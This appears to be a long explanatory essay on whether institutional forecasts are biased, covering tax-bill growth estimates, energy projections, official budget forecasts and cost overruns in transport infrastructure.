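Five of the eight estimates in the table leave out the higher interest rates that the government would pay because of the bill's debt. Counting the bill's economic effects lowers the cost in all five and raises it in the other three. The budget office's estimate rises because growth would have reduced deficits by $85 billion but interest would have added $517 billion, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO*. Under the accounting used in the five estimates, the budget office would have reported a small saving from these effects. Interest does not explain every increase, though, since Penn Wharton's figure for the final law rises by about $0.4 trillion even without it.

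How much government borrowing raises interest rates depends partly on how freely savings move between countries, known as capital mobility. If foreign lenders supply all of the extra money, American firms can borrow as before and investment doesn't fall, although part of the country's income then goes abroad as interest. If foreigners supply none, every dollar has to come from American savers, and much of it would otherwise have gone into private investment. The Tax Foundation doesn't account for any harm from debt to interest rates or growth, which comes close to assuming full mobility. This choice matters more in longer-range estimates. Penn Wharton expects output to be 4.6 percent lower after 30 years. Page, of the Tax Policy Center, likewise expected the House bill to raise output at first and lower it within 25 years, in *House’s One Big Beautiful Bill Modestly Boosts Short-Term Growth,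 Hurts Long-Term Outlook*.

Debt does not account for the size of the Council of Economic Advisers' estimate. The White House's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026) uses an elasticity of −1 for business investment, so a 1 percent fall in the cost of using capital raises investment by 1 percent. The council calculates that letting corporations deduct the full price of equipment at once, instead of over several years, lowers that cost by about 4.8 percent. Equipment investment therefore rises by about 4.8 percent, which adds 0.18 percent to output in the long run. An elasticity of −0.5 would halve both increases.

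The council estimates that all the business provisions together add only 0.4 to 0.6 percent to output after four years. It estimates that the tax cuts for households add 3.6 to 4.2 percent, partly because people work more and spend more. Its baseline assumes that the 2017 tax cuts expire and cause a recession, leaving output about 4 percent lower after four years. Letting them expire would have raised taxes by about $4 trillion over ten years, or a little over 1 percent of output. For the council to be right, each extra dollar of tax would have to reduce output by more than three dollars.

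The Congressional Budget Office starts from much the same assumption about spending but ends up with a far smaller effect. The council assumes that households spend 40 cents of each additional dollar, and the budget office assumes between 32 and 51 cents, depending on the year. They differ over how long the boost to demand lasts. In the budget office's model, an extra dollar of demand adds $1.15 to output over the first year. The Federal Reserve then keeps interest rates higher in response, and in the second year output falls below what it would have been, which reduces the total gain to 50 cents. In the council's figures, more than half of the gain in year four disappears by year ten, so a large temporary boost is still present in year four, when the budget office's boost from demand would have ended.

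The budget office's own low and high estimates of the first-year effect, $0.38 and $1.90, differ by a factor of five.

Estimators also have to judge how a tax cut affects the labor supply. It encourages people to work more by raising their take-home pay for each extra hour, but it also lets them reach the same standard of living in fewer hours. Estimators must decide which effect is stronger, and research on how economists' politics relate to their estimates suggests that left- and right-leaning authors may differ on this parameter, among others.

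The choice of baseline can change the headline cost more than any of these assumptions. Against current law, under which the 2017 tax cuts would have expired, the act reduces revenue by $4.5 trillion. Against current policy, which assumes the tax cuts would have continued, the White House puts the loss at $0.7 trillion. With spending cuts included, the act reduces deficits on this second baseline by $365 billion, even before counting any economic growth. Both revenue figures are correct for their baselines, but a government defending the act has an obvious reason to prefer the second.

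### Politics or method?

The think tanks' estimates line up only loosely with their politics. The American Enterprise Institute, which is conservative, and the Tax Policy Center, whose parent organizations are usually placed to the left of center, both expected the 2025 bill to raise output by 0.4 percent, as did the budget office. The Tax Foundation's estimate was higher, but it also criticized the White House. In *Big, Beautiful Bill Will Raise Both Growth and Deficits*, its economist McBride complained about politicians' "outlandish claims" and cited the council's report as an example.

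The Tax Foundation's higher figures mostly reflect how its model treats debt, not an adjustment for one bill. But an institution's convictions can shape its model. People who think that tax rates matter a lot for growth and deficits matter little will find it more natural to use a model without crowding out. They may also apply for jobs where colleagues use one, which would be selection. Applying the model consistently to every bill doesn't remove the problem, because a model that leaves out the harm from debt will make tax cuts look better every time.

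The exception to the loose pattern is the president's own council. In 2025, its estimate of output in 2034 was more than twice the next highest, and its 2017 estimate was also well above the others. Its estimates exceed even those of a think tank sympathetic to tax cuts, which suggests that the employer matters more than general political leaning. The president chooses the council's members, so the high estimates could result from whom the president picks or from influence on them once appointed. The council was at least consistent in using an investment elasticity of −1 in both years.

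Both acts came from the same president and party, which limits what they can show. A better test would compare the same institutions on a tax increase proposed by a Democratic president. If the Tax Foundation's model is simply more sensitive to tax rates, it should predict a larger loss than the other models. If the council's estimates follow the president's position, they should be unusually favorable to that bill too.

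### Checking the 2017 estimates

Revenue is the easiest part to check. In April 2018 the budget office estimated that the 2017 act would reduce revenue by $163 billion that fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Economic Effects of the 2017 Tax Revision* found that corporate tax revenue came in about $40 billion lower than projected. Individual taxes came in higher than projected and offset most of that shortfall, so total revenue was only about $9 billion below the projection.

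The 2017 act's effect on revenue is harder to judge in later years. The White House argues that the act was "fiscally sound" because real revenue in 2024 was as high as the budget office had projected for that year without it. But the office made that projection in 2017, before a pandemic, high inflation and several new laws. The Congressional Budget Office (2018) itself cautions that legislation passed after a projection complicates any comparison with results. The 2024 total therefore doesn't show how much revenue the country would have raised under the old tax rates.

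The same difficulty applies to growth. The White House points out that the economy grew faster after 2017 than the budget office had forecast in January of that year, and growth in 2018 was strong. But Congress also increased spending soon after the tax cut, which would have raised output for a while anyway. If the act added 0.1 points a year to growth, as the Joint Committee thought, the effect would be too small to distinguish from ordinary forecast errors. A claim of 0.7 points a year for a decade is easier to test, because the economy would be visibly larger by the end.

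The council's method predicts that investment will rise most in the types of equipment and buildings whose tax treatment improved most. The Congressional Research Service found that investment rose significantly in 2018, but that the differences between types of assets did not appear to match the incentives. The White House says its investment model "accurately estimated" the effects of the 2017 act. The two statements are hard to reconcile, although a single year of data is limited evidence.

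It is too soon to check estimates of the 2025 act. The council's forecast may never be testable in its current form, because it compares output with a recession that the act supposedly prevented. If the economy grows at an ordinary 2 percent a year, the council can say the economy would have shrunk without the act. Other policies will also make the act's effects harder to isolate. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) projects that higher tariffs will reduce deficits by $3.0 trillion over ten years and that the act will increase them by $4.7 trillion.

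### Estimates of climate policy

Economists had a similar dispute about climate policy in the 1990s, before the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Some studies found that the United States could cut emissions at a profit, and others predicted serious damage to the economy. One of the pessimistic papers, by Montgomery, appears in *The Costs of Kyoto* (Montgomery, Fisher and Lal 1997). He adapted it from a study that the consulting firm Charles River Associates had prepared for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association.

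Repetto and Austin, in *The Costs of Climate Protection*, took a step back in 1997 and asked why the models disagreed. They used a meta-regression to relate the predicted changes in output to the modelers' assumptions. Eight assumptions largely determined the predicted cost of reaching a given emissions target. The most important ones for policy include:

- whether the government uses the revenue from a carbon tax to cut other taxes, such as those on wages
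- whether a country can pay for cheaper emission cuts abroad and count them toward its own target
- whether energy that does not come from fossil fuels becomes available at a reasonable price

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with none of these features predicts that cutting emissions by a fifth will cost 2 percent of output. Cutting other taxes saves 0.8 points, buying emissions cuts abroad saves 0.7 and cheap non-fossil energy saves 0.9. A model with all three predicts a gain of 0.4 percent of output.

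DeCanio (1997), in *Economics of Climate Change*, also found that assumptions predict both the size of the effect on output and whether it is a loss or a gain. The Pew Center's *An Introduction to the Economics of Climate Change Policy* suggests that readers of any such estimate also ask how fully it counts avoided environmental damage and whether it includes all the ways firms and consumers can respond to higher energy prices.

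Repetto and Austin concluded that "reasonable choices" about the eight assumptions make the cost of substantial cuts quite low or even negative. The regression can't show which choices are reasonable, and they had a stake in that question too, because their publisher, the World Resources Institute, produced the study as part of an initiative with private companies to find policies that would meet strong climate protection goals. Explaining the spread by assumptions also doesn't rule out an influence from sponsors, because a trade association can hire a firm whose usual assumptions produce high costs.

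Institutions disagreed again in 2009 over the cost of the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped emissions and required companies to hold a tradable permit for each ton they emitted. The Congressional Budget Office put its net cost at about $175 per household in 2020, and the Environmental Protection Agency estimated $80 to $111 a year. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, estimated $1,870 for a family of four.

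Much of this gap came from what each institution measured. The budget office counted what households would lose after they got back most of the value of the allowances. Heritage took the expected fall in the whole economy's output in 2020, $161 billion or a little under 1 percent, and divided it by the population. The budget office separately estimated that output would be 0.25 to 0.75 percent lower that year, so the two estimates of lost output were much closer than the headline figures.

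Two industry groups, the National Association of Manufacturers and the American Council for Capital Formation, estimated that the bill would reduce output in 2030 by 1.8 to 2.4 percent. They used the model of the government's own Energy Information Administration, but with tighter limits on new low-carbon technology and on offsets, which are emission cuts that companies pay for elsewhere. In the agency's main scenarios, the price of an allowance in 2030 ranged from $41 to $191 a ton, depending largely on whether offsets and new technology were available. The industry groups' limits were pessimistic but not absurd, and the estimate alone doesn't show whether the groups chose them out of conviction or because they raised the estimated loss. The Senate never passed the bill, so nobody could compare any of these forecasts with the result.

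## Do energy agencies and budget offices err in one direction?

Estimates of what a tax act did are hard to check because nobody can observe the same economy without the act. Forecasts from energy agencies and budget offices, such as coal use in ten years or the deficit in three, can eventually be compared with the real figures. Because these bodies publish the same kinds of forecasts year after year, their records can show whether they tend to err in the direction that suits them.

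### House effects and forecast bias

A house effect is a forecaster's persistent deviation from other forecasters. When several forecasters predict the same quantity, an analyst can split each forecast into three parts:

forecast = period average + house effect + noise

The period average is the mean of everyone's forecasts for that year. The house effect is what one forecaster typically adds to that mean or subtracts from it, and the noise is whatever remains. House effects sum to zero across the group, and an analyst can calculate them before anyone knows the outcome. Forecast bias, a persistent average error in one direction, requires the outcome:

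forecast bias = average of (forecast − outcome)

Suppose a finance ministry and a bank both forecast economic growth for three years.

| Year | Ministry | Bank | Average forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Mean | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The ministry's house effect is +0.5 points and the bank's is −0.5, but the ministry's forecast bias is +1.0 and the bank's is zero. If four other forecasters had published the same numbers as the ministry, the average forecast would have been 2.8 percent, and the bank would have looked like an outlier even though it was the only accurate forecaster.

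Once the noise averages out, a forecaster's bias equals its house effect plus the bias of the group's average. House effects therefore can't be used to detect an error that all the forecasters share.

### American energy projections

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the statistical agency of the Department of Energy. By law, no other government official has to approve its forecasts. The main projection in its Annual Energy Outlook, the reference case, assumes that current laws stay in place and that temporary ones expire on schedule. The Congressional Budget Office follows a similar rule when it estimates the cost of tax bills.

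EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares reference cases published since 1994 with what happened. The agency overestimated 20 of 31 quantities more often than it underestimated them. The table shows some of the quantities. The figures for electricity sources start in the mid-2000s.

| Quantity | Projections that were too high | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Coal-fired electricity | 97.8% | 48.8% |
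| Total energy consumption | 81.3% | 9.2% |
| Nuclear electricity | 63.2% | 3.9% |
| Crude oil production | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Solar electricity | 19.9% | 46.2% |
| Wind electricity | 16.2% | 29.4% |
| Gas-fired electricity | 8.1% | 19.8% |

An unbiased forecaster would be too high about half the time. But these percentages overstate how much evidence there is, because one surprise affects many projections. If power plants burn unexpectedly little coal in 2019, every earlier projection of coal use for that year turns out too high. Errors for different energy sources are also linked, because electricity from all sources has to add up to demand. A projection with too much coal will usually have too little of something else.

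Almost any projection error benefits someone, so who benefits is weak evidence of bias. High coal projections suit the coal industry, for example, and low solar projections suit solar's competitors. A better test is whether the errors change with the administration, and those of the US Energy Information Administration mostly don't. Nearly every coal projection since the 2007 edition of its Annual Energy Outlook was too high, under presidents of both parties. The agency also missed the boom in American oil and gas. Its reference cases from 1998 to 2018 all projected that the country would be a net importer of petroleum in 2020, but it became a net exporter in late 2019.

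EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) attributes most of these errors to the agency's method and to unexpected developments. Congress repeatedly extended wind and solar tax credits that the reference case had assumed would expire, and new efficiency rules held down energy use. Shale gas drilling became much more productive than the agency's modelers had assumed. In some years, gas production exceeded even the projections in a case that assumed faster oil and gas development.

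Under the current-laws rule, the agency doesn't have to guess what Congress will do, but it has known for years that the rule leads to low projections for renewable energy. The agency says its projections are "not statements of what will happen". That is a fair defense of the modelers, but a weaker one when a company or legislator uses the reference case as a forecast.

### Why forecasters kept underestimating solar power

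The International Energy Agency (IEA), set up after the 1973 oil crisis, advises more than 30 member governments, mostly of rich countries. Its annual World Energy Outlook has long underestimated solar power. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a graph by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra. In one edition after another, the IEA's main scenario projected that the world would keep adding about as much solar capacity each year as it had just added. When actual additions grew, the next edition started from the higher number and again projected flat additions. The 2018 edition even projected that yearly additions would decline until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

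Suppose the world adds 10 gigawatts of solar capacity this year and annual additions then grow by 25 percent a year. The world will add about 416 gigawatts over the next ten years, but a forecaster who assumes additions stay flat will predict 100. A year later, the forecaster updates the starting point to 12.5 gigawatts and predicts 125 for the following ten years, when the true figure is about 520. The second forecast is too low by the same proportion as the first.

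The IEA's critics sometimes suspect that its origins in oil explain these errors. The best evidence against this is that Greenpeace, an environmental group with reason to expect a lot of solar power, also forecast too little. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* reports that the IEA predicted growth of 16 to 32 percent a year between 1998 and 2010, when the actual average was 38 percent. Greenpeace's scenarios from 2007 to 2010 were the most optimistic of all, but Greenpeace still expected the initially high growth to slow to between 24 and 32 percent a year.

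A study of every World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine describes, found that the IEA's projections were largely accurate for total energy demand, which grew more steadily, but far too low for renewable growth. This suggests the method failed on a fast-growing technology. It is harder to explain why the IEA kept the method for so long after outsiders had pointed out the problem. An interest in the outcome could have made the IEA more willing to tolerate the error, even if the error had another cause.

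The IEA eventually made large revisions to its forecasts. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, calculated that the agency's 2022 forecast of growth in renewable energy was 76 percent higher than its forecast two years earlier. The agency attributed the latest increase to new government policies.

### Oil demand and the pressure on the IEA

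The IEA's main rival in forecasting oil demand is OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, which forecasts that demand will keep growing until 2050. Its members sell oil, so they have an interest in people believing this. According to Rigzone's *IEA Backs Bullish Oil Demand Growth Scenario in Tone Shift*, OPEC's secretary-general accuses the IEA of an "anti-oil narrative". Many of the IEA's members import oil and have promised to cut emissions, so the IEA can be suspected of bias too. The gap between the two organizations is a house effect, and nobody will be able to measure either side's bias on 2050 demand for a long time.

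Nor does the IEA call its scenarios forecasts. In its 2024 edition it published three, and all of them had oil demand flattening or falling this decade. The 2025 edition changed the set. IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* describes the main scenarios:

- Current Policies counts only measures already in force and takes a "cautious" view of how fast new technologies spread. Oil demand rises from about 100 million barrels a day to 113 million in 2050.
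- Stated Policies also counts measures that governments have formally proposed. Oil demand levels off at 102 million barrels around 2030 and then slowly declines.
- Net Zero works backward from the goal of eliminating net carbon dioxide emissions from energy by 2050.

The IEA had last published its Current Policies scenario in 2019. It left out the Announced Pledges scenario, in which governments fully meet their climate targets, and said it would return to those targets once it had a fuller set of new ones.

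The change followed open pressure from the United States. In July 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the IEA's modeling of a peak in fossil fuel use "total nonsense" and said his government would either reform the agency or withdraw its support, according to The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years* (2025). The IEA denied that it had brought back the scenario because of this pressure, saying that the outlook had become more uncertain and that its member governments wanted to see several scenarios.

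Groups on opposite sides do not believe the denial. The Institute for Energy Research, an American policy group that welcomed the change, says Wright forced it. In a statement on Common Dreams, *WEO shows oil and coal still set to peak* (2025), Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels, says the scenario returned under US pressure. Both have a reason to give this account, since the institute can claim a victory and Oil Change International can dismiss the scenario.

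The assumptions in the IEA's new Current Policies scenario are open to criticism. The scenario holds yearly solar additions at about 540 gigawatts until 2035. Bousso (2025), in *IEA's bullish oil outlook is a nod to Trump*, questions its assumption that electric cars will stay at about 15 percent of sales outside China and the European Union. But the IEA projected flat solar additions long before Wright took office. It also did not simply restore its old numbers. AGSI (2025), a think tank on the Gulf states, points out that oil demand in the new scenario is significantly lower than in the 2019 version.

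Adding a scenario with more oil was defensible on the merits. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* complains that the IEA based all its 2024 scenarios on the assumption that countries would meet various climate goals. The center is an advocacy group, but three scenarios in which oil demand soon stops growing are a narrow range for a question this uncertain. The scenario the IEA dropped after 2019 was the one least welcome to climate campaigners, so leaving it out also needs an explanation. The think tank Ember, by contrast, argued that even the IEA's Stated Policies scenario understates how fast clean technology will grow, according to Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025). The IEA can be wrong even when both sides criticize it, as its solar record shows.

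A better test came in February 2026, when Wright gave the IEA about a year to abandon net zero or lose the United States as a member. Business Standard's *US gives IEA one-year deadline to drop net zero focus* (2026) puts American dues at about $6 million of a $22 million budget, or 27 percent, while The Irish Times gives 14 percent. Losing either share would be serious. Wright praised the agency's director, Fatih Birol, for restoring the Current Policies scenario, and the ministers' meeting that week ended without a joint communiqué for the first time since 2017, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US threatens to leave IEA if net zero focus remains* (2026). Wright repeated the threat in September, as Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026) reports.

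The IEA's November 2026 outlook nevertheless kept Net Zero alongside the other two scenarios, according to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026). That year's war in Iran disrupted oil and gas shipments from the Gulf, and the outlook also added a case in which governments respond by moving faster to electricity. In this case, world oil demand in 2035 is 97 million barrels a day, compared with just over 101 million under Stated Policies, according to Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026).

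The pressure may well have helped to bring back a scenario in 2025, and the choice of scenarios affects the headlines. There is much less evidence that it changed the numbers within scenarios. Projected oil demand in 2050 under Stated Policies rose from 93.1 million barrels a day in the 2024 edition to 96.9 million in the 2025 edition, but the United States had changed its energy policies between the two, and a scenario based on government policy should change when policies do.

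### Governments forecasting their own budgets

Finance ministries have a clearer stake in their forecasts than energy agencies do, because a government that expects a healthy budget can avoid raising taxes or cutting spending. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts from 33 countries with actual outcomes. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2 percent of national output one year ahead, 0.8 percent two years ahead and 1.5 percent three years ahead. They also overestimated growth by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points over the same periods.

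Weak growth reduces tax revenue, so the two errors are connected. Frankel finds that when growth is one point lower than forecast, the budget balance is worse by about half a percent of output. Over three years, the growth error of 1.8 points would therefore explain about 0.9 points of the 1.5-point budget error. The rest may arise because governments publish a budget target as their forecast and then spend more than they planned.

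The American and British governments' budget forecasts three years ahead were too optimistic by about 3 percent of output, roughly the size of their average deficits. Both governments kept forecasting that their deficits would disappear. The forecasts of Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average.

An honest forecaster could make some of these errors by assuming that recent growth will continue. Consistent with this, governments were more optimistic in booms, when their three-year budget forecasts were too high by a further 0.29 percent of output for every percentage point by which output was above its trend. But a forecaster who only extrapolated would be too pessimistic in slumps and about right on average when output was on trend. The government forecasts Frankel studied were still too optimistic at trend, by 1.4 percent of output at three years.

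He also argues that governments were too optimistic in slumps, because they expected bad times to pass and good times to last. That pattern would be hard to explain by any single neutral rule. The evidence for it is weaker, though. In the full sample, a straight line in which optimism rises from slump to boom explains more of the variation than his pattern does (11 percent against 6 at the two-year horizon).

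Many of the European records cover only 2001 to 2009 and end with a financial crisis that most forecasters did not foresee. A shock that surprises forecasters as a group makes each one's record look biased. Comparing government forecasts with private ones helps to separate bias from shared surprise. Frankel cites a study in which Japan's official growth forecasts were 0.7 percentage points too high on average and significantly less accurate than private ones.

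### When the incentive changes

Euro countries agreed to keep their deficits below 3 percent of output. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* reports that most of those that exceeded the limit forecast every year, until the crisis of 2010, that they would soon be back under it. A neutral method would not systematically produce forecasts just below a legal limit. Studies that Frankel cites found optimistic budget forecasts in Italy, Portugal and other euro members, while Sweden and the United Kingdom, which were not trying to join the euro, tended to overestimate their deficits. The finding for the United Kingdom conflicts with Frankel's own figures, so it depends on the period and forecast horizon.

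Frankel concludes that the limit made forecasts worse, especially in booms, but his regressions support this less firmly than he suggests. In them, euro countries' three-year budget forecasts became more optimistic by 0.54 percent of output for each point that output was above trend. But the regressions don't estimate the effect of booms in other countries, so they don't directly test whether booms affected euro countries more. When booms are left out of the regressions, euro countries' forecasts are significantly more optimistic than other countries' only at the two-year horizon.

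Canada's government underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s. After it adopted a balanced-budget target and stronger rules, it overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to avoid missing the target. Selection of forecasters can't easily explain this reversal, although an unexpectedly strong economy could.

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's forecasts. According to research that Frankel reviews, presidents' forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment were less accurate than those of the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve. The OMB also overestimated revenue from 1986 to 1993 and underestimated it from 1993 to 1999, mostly under Bill Clinton. One study suggests that administrations shade their forecasts to suit their goals, for example by overstating the budget balance when they want to cut taxes.

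This is plausible, but a theory that lets each administration have its own goal can explain an error in either direction. Another study found that Republican administrations predicted too much inflation and Democratic ones too much unemployment. Neither error makes the president look good. The errors seem to reflect sincere worry, since each party overestimated a problem it traditionally emphasizes.

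Frankel's main American example is the White House's 2001 forecast of nearly $5 trillion in budget surpluses over ten years. The outlook soon changed to a deficit of about the same size. But part of that change came from tax cuts and spending increases that the forecast had helped persuade Congress to pass. The Congressional Budget Office also projected trillions of dollars in surpluses that year, so the episode is weak evidence that the White House's interest was to blame.

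### The International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts inflation in countries it also lends to, and the United States is its largest shareholder. *The political economy of IMF forecasts* (Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland, 2008) examined 157 countries between 1999 and 2005 and found that those that voted with the United States in the United Nations General Assembly received lower inflation forecasts as their own elections approached. A low forecast suggests to voters that the government is managing the economy well.

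Countries with large IMF loans also received lower inflation forecasts. Dreher and colleagues call this "defensive forecasting", because a forecast of high inflation would cast doubt on the IMF's decision to lend. But IMF staff might forecast lower inflation without meaning to defend the loan, if they assume that the borrower will carry out the policies it has promised. The EIA's current-laws rule lowers its forecasts for solar power in much the same way.

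That assumption does not explain the link with UN votes and elections, which is the better evidence of influence. But this link holds only under certain conditions, so it is more likely to depend on the choice of specification. An earlier version of the paper, *The Politics of IMF Forecasts*, did not mention elections and reported lower forecasts for countries that voted with the United States.

### Independent fiscal bodies

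If influence causes official optimism, forecasts should improve when politicians no longer control them. Frankel's best example is Chile, which created budget institutions in 2000 to protect its forecasts from political pressure. Its official forecasts of growth and the budget were not too optimistic, even in booms. It also saved most of its extra revenue when the price of copper, its main export, rose between 2003 and 2008. But Chile is only one country, and an unexpected copper boom would have made even ordinary forecasts look cautious.

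Similarly, Frankel cites research that found the Dutch economics agency's growth forecasts were realistic, while other European governments' forecasts were too high.

The United Kingdom handed its official forecasts to a new independent body, the Office for Budget Responsibility, in 2010, after Frankel's data end. The office still repeatedly expected growth in productivity (output per hour worked) to recover from the financial crisis, and lowered its assumption in 2017 after years of weaker growth than it had forecast. These forecasts made the public finances look better than they were, which suited the government, but the office had no obvious reason to want that. Expecting a return to the earlier trend is enough to explain the error.

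## Are forecasts for large projects deceptive, optimistic or selected?

The promoters of a new railway or bridge, unlike Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, have a clear reason to skew their forecasts, because governments are more likely to approve a project that looks cheap and useful.

### Costs and passengers

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared estimated and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries, completed between 1927 and 1998. After adjusting for inflation, they calculated the overrun as the actual cost minus the estimate at the time of the decision to build, as a percentage of that estimate. Costs overran in 86 percent of the projects.

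| Type of project | Number | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% |
| Roads | 167 | 20% |
| All | 258 | 28% |

They included every project with usable data, so the sample is not random. They think it understates overruns, because managers of badly run projects have a reason to withhold their figures. Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester later assembled 2,062 public projects of eight types in 104 countries, according to Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure Projects History of Understated Costs and Overstated Benefits* (2021). Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) report in *Reference class forecasting* that their average overrun for rail was 40 percent.

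Demand forecasts for rail were even worse. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) examined first-year traffic on 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries. Planners overestimated rail passengers by an average of 106 percent if two unusual German lines are excluded, and 65 percent if they are included. At 106 percent, a line forecast to carry 100,000 passengers a day would carry about 49,000. Road forecasts were too low about as often as too high, though half were off by more than 20 percent.

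Errors in cost and passenger forecasts compound. Suppose planners expect a rail line to cost 1 billion and bring benefits of 1.5 billion. If the cost is 45 percent higher and the benefits fall by about 51 percent, in line with passenger numbers, the line costs 1.45 billion and brings about 0.73 billion. The return on each 1.00 spent is then about 0.50, instead of the forecast 1.50.

### The argument that forecasters lie

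Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as the profession gained experience. In their data, cost estimates were too low in almost nine projects out of ten, and the overruns were about as large at the end of a 70-year period as at the beginning. They doubt that a whole profession could stay naively optimistic for that long. Planners have strong incentives to produce low estimates and are rarely penalized for them, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that the best explanation is strategic misrepresentation, which they call lying, in which planners knowingly shade forecasts to get projects approved.

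The most direct evidence of intent comes from the planning scholar Martin Wachs, who interviewed officials, consultants and planners involved in American transit projects. They told him in case after case that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner admitted he had repeatedly lowered a project's cost forecasts and raised its passenger forecasts to please a local elected official. Wachs studied only a few projects and acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

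The demand study also includes stated causes of forecast errors for 234 projects. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common explanation for errors in rail forecasts but not a main one for roads. Some of these explanations came from project managers and others from researchers, and the data don't fully separate the two. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also suggest that politicians who want people to switch from cars to trains may prefer high rail forecasts and low road forecasts, in which case political conviction, as well as money, would bias the forecasts.

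Their own data weaken their argument from one-sided errors, because they include what looks like an honest mistake that skewed forecasts in one direction for years. Danish road traffic fell during the oil crises of the 1970s, and forecasters assumed that the decline would last. When traffic boomed again in the 1980s, their forecasts were far too low, and the average error in Danish road forecasts grew from 3 to 55 percent.

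### Planning from inside the project

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman offers a more innocent explanation, optimism bias, in which planners sincerely underestimate costs and delays or overestimate benefits. He and Amos Tversky argued that planners take an "inside view", thinking about the steps of their own project and the obstacles they can foresee, and neglecting how long similar projects took or what they cost.

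Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, was then asked about comparable teams. He recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. He also thought his own team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

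The story weakens the claim that experienced forecasters would have learned. The expert already knew the record of similar teams, but he didn't use it until someone asked. Still, it is one anecdote, and Cantarelli and colleagues note that Kahneman and Tversky based their theory on a limited set of laboratory experiments.

Eliasson (2024) notes in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* that Flyvbjerg's earlier papers treat misrepresentation as the most important cause, while his more recent ones treat optimism as the main one. Eliasson thinks optimism may be especially common among project managers and lobbyists because optimistic people are drawn to those jobs.

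### Building only what looks cheap

Overruns can also appear when nobody is optimistic or dishonest. Suppose 100 proposed bridges would each cost 100 million. Honest estimators put half of them at 80 million and half at 120 million, so their average estimate is right. The government builds only the bridges with estimates below 100 million. It expects to pay 4 billion for these 50 bridges but pays 5 billion, and each one overruns by 25 percent. The 50 bridges it rejects would have cost 17 percent less than their estimates.

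Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) make this argument in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Selection can also explain why forecasters did not improve. Their estimates would be right on average, so they would have no general bias to correct, and overruns would shrink only if the estimates became more precise. If the estimators had put the bridges at 90 or 110 million, the overrun would fall to 11 percent. The lack of improvement would then mean that early estimates are about as imprecise as they used to be, which is plausible if planners still make them before settling the design or testing the soil.

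Eliasson and Fosgerau tested how large the effect of selection could be, using 461 road and rail proposals considered for Sweden's national plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors and selected the 100 proposals with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. With typical errors of 30 percent, the selected projects had cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15 percent. With errors of 50 percent, both were about 30 percent. The effect also grew when a smaller share of proposals succeeded. When only a tenth did and typical errors were 40 percent, costs overran by almost 40 percent.

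Those figures are close to the real cost overruns, but real forecasts overestimated rail passengers by at least twice as much as the simulated ones. Selection alone could produce an overestimate that large only if rail forecasts were far noisier or competition much stronger than in most of the simulations. Roads fit the selection account better. Their costs overran by 20 percent, but their traffic forecasts were not too high, as one would expect if governments choose roads by cost and pay little attention to predicted traffic. Eliasson and Fosgerau say that predicted costs nearly always affect which projects go ahead, but that studies disagree about whether benefit-cost ratios do.

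They accept that there is substantial evidence of deception by promoters, but argue that overruns alone can't prove it.

### Which estimate counts as the forecast

A project has many cost estimates, from the first sketch to the signed contract, and the size of the overrun depends on which one a researcher uses. *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) attacks the 2002 study's methods and calls the study's choice between error and lying a false dichotomy. It stresses that planners deliberately change projects during design. If a city adds two stations to a tram line, for example, the extra cost doesn't show that the first estimate was wrong. *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) extends the criticism to the optimism explanation and describes its supporting data as "methodological artifacts".

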